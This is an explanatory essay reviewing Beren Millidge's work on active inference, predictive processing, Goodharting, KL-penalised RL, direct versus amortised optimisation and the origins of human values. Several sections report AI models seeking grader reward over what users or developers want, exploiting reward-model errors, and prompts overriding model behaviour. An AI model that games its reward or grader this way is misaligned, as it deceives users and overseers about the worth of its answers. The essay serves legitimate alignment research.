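The evidence objective is highest when the agent always picks the first outcome. The divergence objective is lowest when it reproduces 0.7 and 0.3. The two are related by

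KL(q‖p) = −H(q) − E_q[ln p]

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the evidence objective and the entropy together. In the table, moving from 1 to 0.7 costs 0.25 on the evidence objective but gains 0.61 in entropy.

The entropy of observations equals the expected information gain about hidden states plus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew those states. An agent that keeps its outcomes varied may therefore show curiosity by seeking information, but it may also just seek randomness. A coin toss has the same entropy as the sign naming the right door, so a divergence objective ranks the two equally if the agent has no preference among the possible results. An agent minimising expected free energy would choose the sign, so expected free energy is not simply a divergence objective. Millidge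 and colleagues also found that it bounds the divergence objective only under certain conditions.

Millidge and colleagues also suggest that divergence objectives could explain probability matching. When one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. If exactly one option wins each time, people who do this win 82% of the time, compared with 90% if they always chose the first. The paper's authors argue that the extra exploration could be worthwhile in a changing environment. However, the explanation only works if people's desired distribution is 90% and 10%, and nothing in the objective determines that it would be.

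### Byrnes and Leventov on the free energy principle

Steven Byrnes argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle isn't a useful way to think about agents, which is a separate question from whether expected free energy follows from it. He calls the principle a tautology and objects that it applies equally to bacteria and people, so it is a poor starting point for explaining what is distinctive about human brains. He also thinks it makes simple systems harder to understand. Suppose a lizard's brain runs an RL algorithm that rewards warmth when the lizard is cold. We could say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make this true, but Byrnes thinks this adds confusion and no benefit.

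Byrnes's most specific objection is to treating perception and action as one process. When a prediction about the senses fails, the brain finds out what it should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked. He concludes that perception and action need different learning algorithms.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov answers that a general framework is valuable because nobody knows what design future AI systems will have. Leventov says that which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour is an empirical question, and that active inference is the more general option because it includes RL as a limiting case. Leventov also argues that researchers should study perception and action together as well as separately, since animals perceive in order to act. Leventov cites DishBrain as an example of the theory's use. In this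 experiment, cultures of human or rodent neurons appeared to learn a version of the game *Pong* within five minutes. The experimenters drew on active inference, but Leventov accepts that it should be possible to explain the result without it.

Byrnes has the better argument about algorithms. Even Millidge's 2019 agent, which was built to minimise free energy, needed a separate RL-style training rule for the network that estimated the value of actions. This doesn't undermine Leventov's case for a shared vocabulary, but Leventov also concedes that active inference may be only inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it, which fits what Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley found.

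### Does it have a practical advantage?

In the 2024 retrospective, Millidge concluded that active inference is interesting in theory but offers little practical advantage. Active inference and reinforcement learning (RL) can borrow each other's algorithms, and when an RL agent needs to explore more, researchers can add an information bonus directly. Millidge also considered the evidence from neuroscience quite weak, but was more positive about using structured models for problems with discrete states and about developing Bayesian methods that might eventually compete with standard neural network training.

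The best recent evidence for the structured approach is AXIOM, which Conor Heins, Alexander Tschantz, Christopher Buckley, Karl Friston and others presented in 2025. It represents a game as a set of moving objects, expands its model as it plays and learns without gradient descent. On ten simple games that the team designed, it learned to play well within 10,000 steps and generally outperformed two strong deep RL systems, DreamerV3 and BBF, over that period. AXIOM did learn more efficiently, but it starts with assumptions about objects that the other systems lack, and these could explain its lead even if expected free energy contributed nothing.

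A fair test would separate the objective from the model. When ln p̃(o) is the reward plus a constant, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising reward plus information gain. An RL researcher could use the same objective with an adjustable weight on information gain. Active inference appears to set this weight at 1, but multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as cutting the weight to 0.1, so the theory doesn't settle how curious an agent should be unless it also fixes the scale of the rewards.

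Researchers could settle whether active inference has a practical advantage over reinforcement learning (RL) by giving several agents the same world model, planner, experience and computing budget, and changing only the objective. One agent would maximise reward alone, another would add an information bonus tuned for each task, and a third would minimise expected free energy with its preferences fixed in advance. The tasks should have sparse rewards and hidden information, and include established ones such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores. Active inference would have a practical advantage if its agent matched or beat the one with the tuned bonus across many tasks without any tuning. If it beat only the reward-only agent, the result would show that information bonuses help, which RL researchers already know.

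## What the research implies for aligning AI

In 2023, Millidge gave two main reasons for leaving neuroscience to work on alignment. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, seemed likely to arrive soon, which made safety more urgent. The second was that building AGI no longer seemed to depend on neuroscience. Millidge had once thought it would require, or at least greatly benefit from, knowing how the brain assigns credit. After the release of GPT-4, Millidge thought that larger models, simple objectives and backprop would probably be enough, and that developers could scale up at least another hundredfold without better hardware.

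If that is right, the earlier research matters to alignment for its ideas about goals and optimisation rather than as a design for future AI. Millidge wrote in 2024 that this research had led indirectly to two distinctions that are relevant to safety, one between evidence and divergence objectives and the other between direct and amortised optimisation. Millidge's views on human values draw much more on language models than on the earlier research.

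### Is an agent that minimises prediction error safe?

Predictive processing is a broad theory of mind in which perception and action work by reducing prediction error. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argued that future AGI will probably work this way, whether because developers choose this design, because it is the easiest route, or because nothing else can produce general intelligence. Ratoff concluded that such an AI would come to share human moral motivations, whatever motivations it started with.

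As Millidge reconstructs the argument, most human behaviour is fairly moral and almost none of it involves taking over the world. An agent that learned to predict this behaviour, and acted to make its predictions come true, would behave the same way. Safety would then not depend on every developer choosing good goals. This matters to Ratoff because bad actors would ignore any rule about which goals to choose.

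Millidge replied in 2022 that this is true of only one kind of predictive agent. An agent that instead chooses the most probable behaviour, given a record of human behaviour, would imitate people. It might notice a way to seize power, but it would not act on it, because people hardly ever do. Greater intelligence would only make it a better imitator. Millidge thought such an agent would be safe but largely useless, since it would behave like an average human and the world already has plenty of those.

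However, an agent can also minimise the gap between the actual world and the one its designers want. Millidge's 2019 agent worked this way, as its expectations encoded the task's reward. An agent that "expects" a world full of paperclips will keep making paperclips until its prediction errors disappear. Predictive processing is therefore consistent with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal.

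An active inference agent needs some expectations that evidence cannot change. If a cold agent learned to expect cold, it would never move somewhere warm. The designers choose these fixed expectations, so a bad actor could choose harmful ones. Ratoff could answer that an agent surrounded by people would gradually revise its expectations to match theirs, but the fixed expectations would stay the same.

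Language models are evidence for this part of Millidge's reply but against the claim that imitators are useless. Developers first train them to predict text, mostly written by people, and much of their usefulness comes from this stage. The average human was the wrong comparison because a model that has learned to imitate millions of writers can answer as a lawyer in one conversation and as a programmer in the next.

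Imitation limits what a model can do, as Millidge illustrates in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. If someone asked a perfect imitator for a textbook from 2100 that solves alignment, it would produce what people today would write under that title, because its training data contain no such book. Imitation is also less safe than Ratoff's argument suggests, because human writing includes many villains and a prompt can get a model to play one. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge points out that a language model has no protected identity that would let it disregard its prompt.

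After training language models to imitate text, developers trained them further with RL, and there is now some evidence of what this adds. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models try to please the grader, the system that scores their answers during training. A model that seeks reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. But if a model learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code and starts using it, it may simply have inferred that users like that style too.

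The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore trained models on synthetic documents to teach them that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run without safety training, and the later versions sided more with the grader.

Because all the versions came from one run, the additional RL is the most likely cause. The run didn't include safety training, so we can't tell from the result how strongly released models seek reward. But it gives us reason to doubt that a model that starts out imitating people will keep their motives no matter how its developers train it afterwards.

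### Does Bayesian uncertainty prevent Goodharting?

Goodharting means optimizing a proxy for a goal so hard that the proxy stops tracking the goal. A school does this if it raises test scores by teaching pupils nothing except how to pass the test. Millidge argued in 2024 that extreme Goodharting ultimately comes from agents that ignore or misjudge their uncertainty, including uncertainty about what they should value, and that better-calibrated uncertainty can fix it.

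One of Millidge's proposals is distribution matching. The agent turns the reward r into a desired distribution over outcomes, p ∝ exp(r), and tries to make the distribution of actual outcomes match it, instead of looking for the single outcome with the highest reward. This is a divergence objective, which favours variety as well as high reward. The proposal comes directly from Millidge's research on exploration.

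Millidge gives two reasons to expect distribution matching to be safer than reward maximisation. First, errors are likely at the exact maximum of a learned reward function, which is the outcome a maximiser pursues, while distribution matching spreads probability over all the roughly acceptable outcomes. Second, this spreading works against outcomes with very low entropy, which include many catastrophes, such as a universe containing nothing but paperclips.

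Suppose an agent has 100 plans. Ninety-nine are good and have a reward of 5, while one is harmful but has a higher reward by mistake.

| Reward of the harmful plan | Chance that a maximiser picks it | Chance under distribution matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100% | 17% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% |
| 15 | 100% | Over 99% |

Distribution matching helps when the error is small, but a large enough error outweighs all the good plans combined.

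Developers of language models already use a similar method. They often train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then use RL to increase the reward while penalising the language model for moving away from its original distribution, π₀. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising reward without the penalty makes the model's distribution of answers collapse. With the penalty, the best possible model is

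π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets out, so penalised RL is also a divergence objective.

The main difference from Millidge's proposal is the prior. Distribution matching favours variety of any kind, whereas the penalty favours answers that the original model would have given anyway. When β is very large the model remains an imitator, and when β is close to zero it pursues only the reward. Most language models fall between the imitator and the goal-seeker, which Millidge's reply to Ratoff treated as separate kinds of agent.

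Whether the penalty prevents Goodharting depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Extreme errors are very rare if the model's errors follow a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and much more common if they follow a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best model become as useful as we like. With heavy-tailed errors, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

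Suppose, for example, that the original model gives an answer with a mistaken reward of 10,000 once in 100 million tries. Raising the probability of that answer to 1% adds about 100 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.13. If an answer with a mistaken reward of 1,000,000 appears once in a trillion tries, raising its probability to 0.1% adds about 1,000, and the divergence is only about 0.02. The model can get more and more reward for a smaller and smaller KL penalty while nearly all its answers stay the same. If the errors in the reward followed a bell curve, these answers would be so rare that the penalty would grow faster than the reward.

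Kwa and colleagues also measured several reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so their result is more a reason for concern about future reward sources than about the models they tested. They point out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

A well-informed Bayesian agent could do better than a fixed penalty. If good answers usually have a reward of about 10 and one has a reward of 10,000, the agent should conclude that the score is probably a mistake. Basic distribution matching does not do this, because it treats the reward as known. The agent also needs a realistic idea of how its reward can be wrong. If it believed large errors were impossible, it would accept the 10,000 as correct.

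Millidge, who posts on LessWrong as beren, accepts that Bayesian methods depend on having a suitable prior, and suggests choosing priors cautious enough that researchers can prove a limit on how much Goodharting will occur. No such proof yet covers the reward models that developers use for open-ended tasks. Millidge later pointed out, also on LessWrong, that the rules of chess settle who won, but most real tasks have no perfect judge. An AI can then find answers that the reward model accepts but a person would reject, and paying people to check them all would cost too much. Uncertainty can therefore reduce Goodharting only to the extent that the agent knows where its reward is unreliable.

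### Direct and amortised optimisation

Direct optimisation means searching for the best action anew in each situation, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. Amortised optimisation means learning a function that outputs good actions without a new search. A chess network trained on millions of games can do this. The method is called amortised because the heavy computation of training is spread over many later uses, each of which needs little computation.

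Millidge took the distinction between direct and amortised inference from variational inference, where an algorithm finds a good belief for each observation. Predictive coding does this directly, since the small network from the background section has to settle again for every new pair of input and output. But while its weights stay fixed, the middle unit always settles at (2x + 3y)/10 for an input x and an output y. A network that had learned this formula could give the value immediately, which would be amortised inference.

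Millidge argues in his essay that direct and amortised optimisers have different safety problems. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find actions unlike anything it has done before, so safety depends almost entirely on its reward function. An amortised optimiser generalises from its training data. More computing power mainly helps it fit the data better, so if the data contain little dangerous behaviour, a more capable model should be safer. The main risk is that it generalises badly to unfamiliar situations.

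This is more reassuring for imitation learning than for RL. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an RL agent creates its own training data by exploring. If it explores enough, it will find and learn harmful strategies that earn reward. Removing those strategies from the data could be as hard as removing them from a direct optimiser's search.

An amortised optimiser might also learn to search. Millidge acknowledged this in a postscript but thought it would be difficult for networks that compute each output in a fixed number of steps. Millidge also noted that a model could get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back later. Models such as o3 now do this routinely when they write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so the limit offers much less protection than it did.

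The reward-seeking results also pose a difficulty for Millidge's account, in which amortised agents repeat and generalise whatever earned reward in the past rather than aiming at reward itself. The later versions of o3 gave more weight to newly learned beliefs about what the grader would reward, which is hard to explain as repeating old behaviour. They may have learned a general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing it. An agent with that habit would pursue reward even though its training was amortised.

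Millidge thinks most of the danger comes from systems that combine the two methods. In a March 2024 comment, Millidge gave the example of agents like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, so the agent can search the game without trying every possible move. The network then trains on the results of the search, and the improved network guides a better search. The search can find strategies that no human example contains, so the training data no longer limit what the system can do.

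In another comment, Millidge mentions a possible safeguard. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas argues that search improves on a trained network by roughly one step of Newton's method, a standard way of refining an approximate solution. If so, researchers might be able to calculate how far planning can move an agent from its trained behaviour. But a system that repeatedly trains on its own search results takes many such steps, so a limit on one step would not be enough.

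Millidge traces the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation to studying reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. The concern about combining them is based mainly on AI systems that play games.

### Where do human values come from?

In *Computational anatomy of human values*, Millidge argues that the values people want an AI to have are mostly concepts learned from language and culture. The cortex learns to predict what people say and do, much as a language model learns to predict text. People constantly praise, blame and instruct each other, so concepts such as fairness and cruelty become prominent in what the cortex learns.

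The brain's reward system then learns to treat some of these concepts as good and others as bad, and extends each judgement to related concepts. Millidge thinks this is why political opinions come in clusters. If people often hear two positions together, approval of one spreads to the other, even when they aren't logically connected.

These concepts can guide behaviour in two ways. People can plan by asking what they should do and letting their model of the world fill in the answer. The cortex can also send its judgements back to the reward system, so that acting on a value becomes rewarding and eventually habitual. Innate drives take over when people are hungry or in danger, but Millidge thinks culture can greatly influence behaviour the rest of the time.

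The essay draws only loosely on the earlier research. Millidge says its major influences include Byrnes and shard theory, which describes values as collections of learned responses to particular situations. The essay mentions predictive coding only as an example of how the cortex might learn. It describes planning by assuming a good outcome and working out how to reach it, which resembles active inference, but Millidge's examples come from machine learning. The account could be right even if both theories of the brain were wrong, as long as the brain learns by prediction in some way.

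If Millidge is right, a language model should learn human value concepts just from human text. The harder problems are getting RL to make the model act on those concepts and preventing strong optimisation from exploiting their flaws. Millidge observed in 2023 that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Its human feedback probably included no such songs, so it seemed to have generalised from a broader idea of what its trainers approved of. But users could override its usual behaviour with elaborate prompts, so those concepts did not reliably control what it did.

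Byrnes puts much more emphasis on innate drives and the brain circuits that produce them. In a 2025 post, he argued that a person who faces a strange new moral question can keep consulting built-in social instincts, whereas an AGI might form a preference almost at random, or end up disliking everything and doing nothing.

Millidge replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions. These intuitions come from human text and from RL in which an AI gives feedback based on written principles. Millidge also argued that much of morality cannot be innate. Hardly anyone before the 18th century felt anything like the utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare, and most people who lived alongside slavery did not object to it. Some people now feel this utilitarian concern strongly because they have absorbed the ideas behind it.

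This history shows that culture can change what people care about much faster than evolution could, but culture may still need help from instincts to do so. Campaigners against slavery appealed to compassion, and a person without compassion can learn the same principles and remain unmoved. Millidge partly accepts this, writing that reverse-engineering some human social instincts, including compassion, is probably important.

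Much of the remaining disagreement is about what makes an agent care about a concept it already understands. Research on language models suggests that training can do this. Models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, can start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Researchers have often traced the change to one or a few directions in the model's internal activity. Millidge thinks this suggests that models represent morality in a fairly simple way, and that the effects of training in good behaviour might spread just as widely. If so, the effects of a small mistake in training could spread widely too.

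Which view is more useful also depends on what kind of AI developers build. The case for learned values is strongest for language models, because developers can describe what they want in words whose meanings the model has already learned. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that a later kind of AI will learn continually on its own, from reward functions written in code. He expects this to bring back an older problem, in which an AI follows its specification literally instead of with common sense. Neither code nor genes can refer to kindness in a simple way, yet most people care about being kind, which is a good reason to study how innate drives help to make them care.
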